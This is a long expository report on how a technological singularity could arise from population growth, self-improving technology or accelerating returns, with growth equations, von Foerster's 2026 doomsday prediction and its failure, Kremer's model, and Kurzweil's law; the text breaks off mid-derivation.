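# Technological Singularity by Means Other Than Replicating Human Intelligence

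## What "singularity" means, and which versions need no artificial human mind

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. People who use the term today usually mean one caused by a machine with human intelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. But the idea is older than that explanation, and several accounts of it need no artificial mind. They start from population growth, inventions that make further inventions easier, factories that could build more factories, or the way people crowd into cities and networks.

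The word "singularity" came into the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir. It gives no mechanism or date, and Ulam does not make clear which man chose the word. It also does not mention thinking machines, though both men were probably familiar with the idea, since Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computers, automata and the nervous system elsewhere in the memoir. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological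 Singularity* spread the term, also took the remark to be about normal progress.

Von Neumann (1955) had described something close to a mechanism three years before the memoir, in *Can We Survive Technology?* He argued that accelerating technology was running up against the size of the Earth. Faster machines and communications had mostly enlarged the area that large operations cover rather than shortened the time they take, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, territorial expansion, matched by wider political integration, absorbed the strains. By the 1950s little room was left to expand. The clearest example was military. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to stand as military units, and nuclear weapons then made the problem general.

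Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980 and thought nobody could say what would follow it. This forecast looks too gloomy, and Ulam mentions that von Neumann's earlier fear of another calamity right after the Second World War had also proved wrong. But many later accounts follow the same pattern as his forecast, in which an accelerating process meets a fixed limit and has to turn into something else.

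Ulam's singularity could come from technology in general, whereas the intelligence explosion described by the British statistician I. J. Good requires a particular machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good thought this explosion would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people ever needed to make. He expected that its designers would have to understand more about human brains or human thought, and that it would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

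### Nine meanings

Later writers kept both ideas and added more. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings in use. Sandberg did not sort them by whether they need an artificial mind, but this is mostly clear from the definitions.

| Meaning | What happens | Does it need an artificial mind? |
|---|---|---|
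| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and so become smarter still | Yes, in Good's form |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind appears that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field | Usually |
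| Prediction horizon | Beyond some point, present knowledge gives no useful forecast | Not necessarily |
| Phase transition | Society, or life itself, shifts to a new form of organisation | Not necessarily |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis comes | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into slowing | No |
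| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | No |

A prediction horizon can come from superhuman minds, whose plans people could not guess, but ordinary markets can also produce one without anyone becoming more intelligent. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which the quantity on sale sets the price, and the price sets the next quantity. Depending on the shape of the supply and demand curves, the market settles down, cycles, or turns chaotic. In the chaotic case, a tiny error in a forecaster's knowledge of the present grows exponentially, making the forecast worthless past a certain point.

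Phase transitions could likewise have different causes. Humanity giving way to artificial intelligences would be one, but theorists reason from biological examples, such as single cells joining into many-celled organisms and animals forming societies. The human counterpart would be people becoming parts of some larger organism. Even the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence need an artificial mind only if the smarter system is a machine. It could instead be a person improved by drugs, genetic changes or an implant.

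Writers often hold several of the nine at once, and Sandberg complains that they conflate things that would probably happen together but need not. A trend in computer prices is evidence of accelerating change, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence is coming or that the future has become unpredictable. Some critics would drop the word "singularity" for this reason. Sandberg also distinguishes local singularities, in which one entity or small group takes off, from global ones, in which the whole economy does, and fast ones from slow. An intelligence explosion might be local and over within days. A singularity without a new kind of mind is usually pictured as global and unfolding over decades or centuries.

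In this report, an account of the singularity is *broad* if its driver is something other than building a mind that duplicates human intelligence. This excludes human-level AI and brain emulation, which would simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. It includes growth that comes from population, invention, production, cities or networks. Computers well short of a human mind are also included, since they count as technology like any other. Enhanced human minds are a borderline case. They are included because the mind already exists and nobody has to build a duplicate, but they could create the same feedback loop as Good's machine, with smarter people finding ways to make people smarter.

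### One equation for growth

Most of the nine meanings concern growth of some kind, and a single equation covers the main possibilities:

X′ = gX^φ

In the equation X′ = gX^φ, X is the amount of technology (or knowledge, population, or output), X′ is how much it increases per year, and g is a positive constant. The feedback exponent φ measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1). Each time X doubles, that rate changes by a factor of 2^(φ−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the last one.

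If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth never stops, but its percentage rate falls towards zero. If φ is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and growth is hyperbolic. This is a form of increasing returns, because doubling the technology more than doubles the yearly addition to it. The doubling times then form a shrinking geometric series, which has a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years.

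The economists Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, solved the equation for all three cases. Starting from X₀ at time zero, with φ different from 1,

X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ))

When φ is above 1 the second term in the square bracket is negative and keeps growing, until it cancels the first. The bracket then equals zero, and X, which is the bracket raised to a negative power, is infinite. That happens at

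t* = X₀^(1−φ) / ((φ−1)g)

This date is the finite-time singularity. The formula simplifies to t* = 1/((φ−1)r) when written in terms of the starting growth rate, r = gX₀^(φ−1). If technology starts out growing at 0.5% a year, the divergence is 200 years away with φ = 2, 2,000 years away with φ = 1.1, and 20,000 years away with φ = 1.01. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, correctly stress that a divergence occurs if the growth rate depends on size to any positive power, however small. But a weak dependence may put the date too far off to matter.

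When φ = 2, X is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so X doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 200 years to go, the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5, and the sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … comes to 200. The table compares this case with the other two, all starting from a size of 1 and a growth rate of 0.5% a year.

| φ | Years taken by the first four doublings | Size after 100 years | Size after 199 years |
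|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 166, 234, 331, 469 | 1.56 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 139, 139, 139, 139 | 1.65 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | 2.00 | 200 |

For a century there is not much to choose between them.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Sandberg gives the example X′ = X(1 + log X), whose solution is an exponential of an exponential, which soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution diverges in finite time. So a record of even very strongly accelerating growth does not by itself establish a finite-time singularity. Whether one occurs depends on the exact form of the feedback, which historical data seldom determine.

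### The ceiling that early data cannot show

The standard model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve, X′ = kX(1 − X/L), where L is the ceiling. While X is much smaller than L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches L, that term shrinks toward zero, and so does growth. Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down at the inflexion point, where X = L/2.

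If such a curve starts at a size of 1, growing at 0.5% a year under a ceiling of 100, it reaches 1.646 after a century, compared with 1.649 for a pure exponential. The hyperbolic curve from the table diverges sooner, but after 50 years it has only reached 1.33, compared with 1.28 for the other two, and a measurement error of 4% would hide the difference.

Better measurements would not necessarily reveal the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data reveal much about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, because the term containing the ceiling is still negligible. In the paper's starkest example, growth is exactly exponential until X reaches half the ceiling, and only then slows. Infinitely many perfect measurements taken before X reaches 1 would fit a ceiling of 2 just as well as a ceiling of 5. The same construction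 works for hyperbolic growth. If X′ = gX² holds until X reaches half of some ceiling and growth then slows, every measurement from before the slowdown will perfectly fit a curve that diverges.

People who fit S-shaped curves tend to place the inflexion point too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted the curve as the cases came in. The estimated turning point moved along with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasts of peak oil are a famous real example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept predicting an imminent peak ever since, but production kept rising. One forecast for the COVID-19 pandemic, from July 2020, was for a total of 14.12 million infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

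A hyperbolic trend does not rule out a ceiling just ahead. Critics usually reply that every such curve is really the bottom of an S, and over a long enough period they are probably right. But the curve doesn't show how tall the S is, and people who estimate its height from the data have mostly guessed too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it helps to know from outside the data what limits the growth. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. An argument about a coming singularity therefore has to be about mechanisms, because the curve alone is consistent with almost any outcome.

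### A divergence is where the equation stops

Sandberg could find few if any defenders of the ninth meaning, infinite technological progress. He regretted that people had dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because the word "singularity" suggested this meaning.

In the earlier case with 200 years remaining, the tenth doubling would take 71 days and the twentieth less than two hours. If X is a human population, biology rules this out by about the fifth doubling, which would have to happen in six years. If X is industrial output, the time it takes to put up a building rules it out not much later. Something that the equation leaves out has to take over before the date, so the equation cannot describe what happens then. Sandberg compares this to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show where those theories stop applying but do not discredit them elsewhere.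 Johansen and Sornette, who fitted divergent equations to population and stock prices, likewise called an infinite population impossible on a finite Earth. They took the divergence as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, like water starting to boil.

Some economists reject such equations. Robert Solow objected that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, so φ cannot be above 1. Hakenes and Irmen applied a similar test to the past. If φ is below 1, running the equation backwards brings knowledge to zero at a finite date (400 years before the start, for φ = ½ in the table), which means knowledge must have arisen from nothing. Only φ = 1 passes both tests, and there is no obvious reason why the real exponent should be exactly 1 rather than 0.98 or 1.03.

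Sandberg instead concluded from this result that a highly simplified model should not be expected to hold for all time, since it may describe the present and the near future well and fail later. In a shorter version of the review, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) even wrote that if finite-time singularities appear whenever knowledge production has economies of scale, this might be a hint that singularity-like growth could occur in the real world.

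The reply to Solow seems right, but it makes the equation less useful for forecasting. If the equation need only hold for a while, we can't infer from its divergence what happens afterwards. Growth could level off, collapse, or enter a faster regime, and only the last of these is what most people hope for or fear from a singularity. The change could also come long before the date of divergence. Sandberg also mentions a selection effect, in which people inclined to believe in a singularity are more likely to fit the sort of model that has one.

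### Physical limits

Even steady exponential growth must end if it needs matter and energy, whether or not a civilisation settles other planets. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach in time t is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. As Sandberg points out, its resources can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time. That limit grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years, so any exponential eventually exceeds it.

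*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) credits a version of this argument to McInnes, who named it the light cage limit in 2002. A civilisation whose use of resources grows exponentially needs an expanding sphere to gather them from, and eventually the sphere's edge would have to move faster than light. At 3% growth a year, that happens when the sphere is only 100 light-years in radius. McInnes imagined that either society would collapse or its members would agree to limit growth. Even growth with the cube of time is an upper bound, because the universe's expansion is accelerating and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that our local group of galaxies will be completely isolated in about 100 billion years.

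Other limits are much nearer. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from present world energy use, 633 exajoules a year, and calculates how many years exponential growth could continue before reaching each limit. This time is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the limit and present use, divided by the growth rate, so it increases slowly even when the limit is vast. The Sun gives out about nineteen trillion times as much energy as people use, but the logarithm of nineteen trillion is only 30.6.

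| Limit | Growth of 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 910 | 300 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3,100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expansion would have to outrun light | 4,400 | 1,300 | 240 |

The 15% column applies the recent growth rate of electricity use by AI data centres to all energy use. Those data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the column is more a thought experiment than a projection.

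The 67-year limit conflicts less than it seems to with *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review which accepts that physical limits must eventually stop growth but judges them very unlikely to block an economic explosion this century. By the time waste heat boiled the oceans' surface, energy use would be about 22,000 times today's. Life would become unbearable well before that, but even a tenth of that heat, which 15% growth would reach about fifteen years sooner, means energy use more than 2,000 times today's. The limit caps how long such growth can last, but leaves ample room for human affairs to change beyond recognition first.

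These limits concern energy and matter. Sandberg is less sure that they limit knowledge, because the physical bound on information is extremely loose. One kilogram of matter within a metre could in principle store around 10^43 bits. But the supply of things worth discovering might run out. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, and each one found makes the next harder to find, then knowledge follows a logistic curve too. The singularity would then be the curve's inflexion point, a short period between having almost no technology and having nearly all possible technology.

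## More people, more ideas: the population account and its date of 13 November 2026

The population account proposes a mechanism for the growth curve that could have been operating since the Stone Age. An invention such as the plough lets the same land feed more people. A larger population has more potential inventors, and their inventions feed still more people. If this loop held for thousands of years, growth was accelerating throughout, and humanity was heading towards a singularity long before computers existed.

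Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, calculated a date for this singularity in *Doomsday*. They found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, the lead author, was a physicist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

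### The 1960 equation

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, which gives the logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow this pattern. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might differ because they communicate. Animals that cannot coordinate compete for food and space, so each newcomer is a burden on the rest. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, and an extra person may then make everybody else safer and better fed. Von Foerster's group therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of population, and estimated that power from the data.

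They found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, in almanacs, encyclopaedias and works of demography, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically lie within about 7% of this curve. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, which makes the feedback exponent φ about 2.

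Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the equation gives a believable population of 200,000 a million years ago. But it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, so it clearly works only for a limited period of history.

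The stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way, giving a range of May 2021 to May 2032. Even the central value, 2026.87, covers several days in the middle of November. Von Foerster's birthday was the 13th, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was why the date was chosen. The choice was a joke, helped by the 13th falling on a Friday.

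### When the equation failed

A month before the date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put world population at about 8.3 billion. Sources agree that the equation failed but differ on when. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, considers it right until the 1990s, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, dates its failure to about 1993. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date it to about 1970.

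We can settle this with the equation's values. The table's population counts up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last is a rounded United Nations estimate.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Count (billions) | Count compared with equation | Yearly growth in the previous decade, equation | Yearly growth in the previous decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
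| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% above | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 12% above | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 70% below | 8.9% | 1.2% |

In the 1950s and 1960s, population grew faster than the equation required and built up a lead. In the 1970s it grew at about the required rate. After that, the equation required ever faster growth while actual growth slowed, but the lead lasted until the mid-1990s. This lead explains the title of a 1987 paper, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists among the follow-up papers in *Papers on World Population*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also finds population ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the date.

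The population departed from the equation in the 1990s, but the growth process that was supposed to produce it had departed by about 1970. The earlier date matters more for a singularity, because the argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating. The 1990 count fits the equation better than the 1970 count does, but this is mostly luck, because the two curves were about to cross.

*Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) dates the reversal a little earlier still. It compares each year's growth rate with that year's population from 1800 to 2023. The growth rate rose with population until 1949, showed no clear relation to it from 1950 to 1961, and from 1962 fell almost linearly as population rose. This is consistent with a date of about 1970, because growth stopped accelerating in the early 1960s and the equation's rising rate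 took roughly another decade to overtake it.

### Where the square comes from

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that growth rises with population and showed that this assumption fits the data. The economist Michael Kremer derived it from two simpler assumptions, one about food and one about ideas.

Let L be population, A the level of technology and Y total output. The amount of land is fixed, so doubling the number of workers less than doubles output:

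Y = A·L^α, with α between 0 and 1

Output per person is therefore A·L^(α−1), which falls as more people crowd onto the same land.

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote on population around 1800. There is some level of income per person, ȳ, at which population stays constant. Above it people have more surviving children, and below it fewer. (This level need not be bare survival.) Population then settles wherever income equals ȳ, and solving A·L^(α−1) = ȳ for L gives

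L = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology thus ends up producing more people and leaves them no richer. Kremer suggests about 2/3 for α, which makes the power 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In terms of growth rates,

L′/L = (A′/A) / (1−α)

The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Ideas are unusual goods because the cost of an invention does not depend on how many people use it. A plough can only be in one field at a time, but the idea of a plough can be in all of them. Twice as many people therefore means twice as many inventions for everyone to use. If b measures how inventive each person is, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage, then

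A′/A = bL

Substituting this into the equation before it gives

L′/L = bL/(1−α), or L′ = [b/(1−α)]·L²

This is the general growth equation with φ = 2, and its solution has the shape of von Foerster's curve.

The exponent of 2 comes from the feedback between technology and population. Technology on its own has an exponent of only 1 in this model, and population can diverge even with a lower one. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a percentage, so that A′ = bL. With α at 2/3, the population growth rate is then proportional to L^(2/3), and population still becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if each advance is harder to find than the last, so that A′ = bL·A^φ with a negative φ, as long as φ is above −2. The growing number of inventors can offset this difficulty, provided that each improvement in technology feeds more of them.

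One objection is that populous countries have often been poor and have not led in technology. Kremer answers that inventions spread, so the model concerns the world's population rather than any one country's. Belgium, for example, is rich because its people and institutions can use technology from everywhere. Kremer also accepts that poor people may have less chance to invent. But with α at 2/3, adding people would slow invention only if a person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income, which seems like a steep increase.

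### Two tests

Kremer first tested whether population growth had been proportional to population size, using estimates for 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Growth generally rose over time, from less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then until the year 1, 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. In the main regression, each extra billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points higher, and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as proportionality requires. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth.

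Bradshaw and colleagues found between 0.33 and 0.46 points per billion for 1800 to 1949, fairly close to Kremer's 0.52. With Kremer's figure and the population of 1990, the formula for the date of divergence gives 36 years, which is again 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kremer and von Foerster were fitting much the same history.

The ancient figures are rough guesses, but Kremer argues that random errors in them would work against the model. If scholars underestimate the population at some date, the growth that follows will look too fast, and small populations will seem to grow quickly. Three other sets of population estimates gave between 0.50 and 0.82 points per billion. A bigger worry is that population and growth both rose sharply in the last two centuries, so a few modern points could produce most of the result. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer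 periods, population explained only 62% of the variation, but the estimate of 0.50 points per billion was almost unchanged.

The figures might also fit a model in which technology accelerates by itself and population follows. To match the long record, technology's own exponent would have to be about 4, so a doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration. There is no particular reason to believe that the exponent used to be 4 and later dropped, though it is possible.

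The second test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology, about 1500 |
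|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Neither of these, nor spear-throwers or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | None, as the last inhabitants had died out |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. If size made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The Tasmanians had even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools.

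But the test covers only five regions, and they differed in ways other than size. A bigger landmass tends to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, so size could have helped through farming rather than through the number of inventors. The model also fits the numbers poorly. It reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if each billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to growth, more than six times the figure from the first test. Even then, it predicts only about a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. Kremer attributes some of the mismatch to bad estimates of the starting population and to differences in land. The test is decent evidence that isolated small groups fall behind, but weak evidence for the square in the equation.

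### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but it can't when technology improves quickly, because people can only have children so fast. Kremer's fuller model therefore makes population growth depend on income. As incomes rise, families at first raise more surviving children, then choose to have fewer once income passes a certain level.

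When technology improves slowly, a small rise in income above ȳ produces enough extra people to bring income back down. As the number of inventors grows, technology improves faster, and population keeps pace only at a higher income. Income therefore rises gradually until it reaches the level at which population grows fastest. After that, technology grows faster than population, income rises more quickly, and birth rates fall. This is the later part of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Kremer mentions several possible reasons for the fall in birth rates: time spent raising children means giving up more income when wages are high, parents invest more in education, and women's time in particular becomes more valuable.

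On this view, the acceleration caused its own end, without famine or any other disaster. Kremer wrote thirty years after growth had peaked, so the fuller model explains the slowdown but did not predict it. It does imply that prosperity caused the slowdown, a claim that can be tested.

Bradshaw and colleagues instead see the turn as a sign that humanity has outgrown what the Earth can sustain, which they put at about 2.5 billion people, although they allow that people's own choices play a part. Most of their demographic evidence seems to favour Kremer. Life expectancy rose and fertility fell throughout the decline in growth. Growth turned down around 1960 in Europe, North America and eastern Asia, but only in 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. If shortages had caused the decline, we would expect more deaths and an earlier downturn in the poorest regions. This doesn't show that present consumption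 is sustainable. Extending the straight-line trend since 1962, Bradshaw and colleagues expect population to stop growing between 2067 and 2076, at 11.7 to 12.4 billion.

The link from ideas to people has broken, but the link from people to ideas may still hold, though not in the simple form A′/A = bL. That equation would make technology improve almost three times as fast with 8.3 billion people as with the 3 billion of 1960, and by 1993 Kremer already had to account for productivity growth that had been flat or falling since the war. He therefore adopted a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, with a power on population as well as on technology. Rough figures for modern growth gave powers of 6/5 for population and 2/5 for technology. With these values, steady population growth of 1% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year, and if population stops growing, technology's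 growth rate falls towards zero. The same account that implied a singularity therefore now implies a slowdown, unless something other than population growth keeps adding inventors.

### Whether anyone meant it

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect infinitely many people. Kremer also supposed that the prediction was made in jest. The last page of von Foerster's paper proposes prevention through a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population that would keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. It also mentions space travel, but regrets that the travellers could not have a permit to return.

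As the date approached, the argument over how to read von Foerster's paper revived. *Science* published a reflection by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, wrote in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall's piece fairly describes the model's originality, early successes and final failure, but misses the humour. Rocha thinks the paper's larger point was that past data cannot predict a complex system that adapts and regulates itself. Von Foerster also wanted people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them.

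Rocha is surely right about the humour. The paper offers less support for the idea that von Foerster expected regulation to come by itself. It describes a control mechanism as extraordinarily difficult to establish, and as something people would have to set up on purpose. Cohen's complaint to Gibbs, that von Foerster had not allowed for people simply choosing to have fewer children, seems fair. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. That is the cut the paper proposed, and although some governments pressed for smaller families, it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen as well.

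### Equations that bend

Other researchers kept the hyperbolic past and changed the equation near the date. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza did this in the 1990s with a single extra term. In von Foerster's curve, the number of people added each year is roughly a constant divided by the square of the time remaining, which becomes infinite when no time remains. Kapitza wrote instead

N′ = C / [(T − t)² + τ²]

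with C about 1.86 × 10^11, T the year 2007, and τ about 42 years, on the scale of a human generation or working life. Long before 2007 the extra τ² makes hardly any difference, and growth looks hyperbolic. Near 2007 it keeps the yearly increase from going above about 105 million. Population then levels off at πC/τ, or about 14 billion.

The political scientist Rein Taagepera began modelling how population and technology interact in the 1970s. A 2014 version of the model adds the Earth's carrying capacity as a third quantity, and population levels off at about 10 billion. Zaccone and Trachenko use an equation in which the growth rate is an exponential function of population, e^(KN)/τ, where τ is a constant unrelated to Kapitza's. When K is positive, growth accelerates to a divergence, which by their figures could have come as early as 2053. When K is negative, growth slows as population rises.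 Their fit requires K to switch from positive to negative around 1970.

All three describe the record better than the 1960 equation. But Kapitza's τ and the change of sign in K build the turn into the formula without explaining it, and an equation whose constants can change sign could have fitted almost any history. Kremer's fuller model gives a reason for the turn, though it is vaguer about dates.

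### A cancelled singularity?

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the turn its best-known name in his essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, also released as a recording by the SSC Podcast (2019). Alexander calls the argument very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The essay holds that population and technology drove each other towards a singularity for thousands of years, until population stopped responding to wealth, and growth stopped accelerating.

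The date is about right, given the figures above, but "cancelled" is more doubtful, at least for population itself. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a theoretical maximum of about 3% a year for human population growth. Von Foerster's equation requires faster growth than that from 1994 onwards, and it would have passed even a 4% maximum in 2002. The acceleration would therefore have ended decades before the divergence even if people had kept wanting large families, and smaller families brought that end forward by twenty or thirty years.

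The word fits technology better, because no such biological limit applies to how fast ideas can accumulate. In Alexander's version, wealth used to turn into food, food into people and people into researchers. A richer society now educates more of its people instead, but this can't keep multiplying researchers the same way. Alexander suggests that AI could restore this feedback loop, since money would then buy more machines to do research. The machines would have to do the work that human researchers did before.

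## Accelerating returns from early life to computer chips

In the population account, technology speeds up because there are more people to invent things. It could also speed up with a fixed number of inventors, if each advance gave them better tools for making the next. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known case for this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He thinks a single process of acceleration runs from the first cells to modern computers, which would make it billions of years older than the human species.

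### How one stage speeds up the next

The law is based on a feedback loop in which an evolving process uses the methods it has produced to make better ones. DNA gave living things a digital record of designs that had worked. During the Cambrian explosion, roughly half a billion years ago, the basic animal body plans became established, and evolution could then improve organs such as the brain much faster. Engineers today design chips with software that runs on earlier chips. In Kurzweil's timeline, the first steps of life took billions of years, the Cambrian ones tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Technology then continued the acceleration, because genes change too slowly to sustain it.

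Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. If that continued, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 15,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He estimated 20,000 because he expected each doubling to take less time than the last.

Critics of exponential trends often cite the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology, or "paradigm", follows a similar S-shaped curve, but he argues that when one paradigm nears its limit, another replaces it and the overall trend continues. Unlike rabbits, which can't produce more grass, people can use better tools to make even better ones.

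Kurzweil's main evidence is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth was therefore faster than exponential, and it continued through four changes of technology.

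In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2011) doubts that such handovers are usually this smooth. He agrees that a new S-curve may begin where the old one ends, but expects a period of slow growth in between. The computing record shows no long lull, though computing may be an unusually favourable case. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that many technologies have not followed the law and that Kurzweil leaves them out. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil also lists DNA sequencing, computer memory and communications, but these are all technologies for handling information. The law seems much better supported for them than for technology in general.

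### A model with and without an infinite date

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities: W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V, the computing power that a dollar buys. Power is proportional to knowledge, and computers help to produce further knowledge:

V = c₁W and W′ = c₂V, so W′ = c₁c₂W

This is the general growth equation with φ = 1, and gives ordinary exponential growth. To get the faster growth in the data, Kurzweil adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows at a steady rate n whatever happens to knowledge. Knowledge now grows with its own size times the resources:

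W′ = c₂NV = kWe^(nt)

where k is the growth rate of knowledge at the start. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

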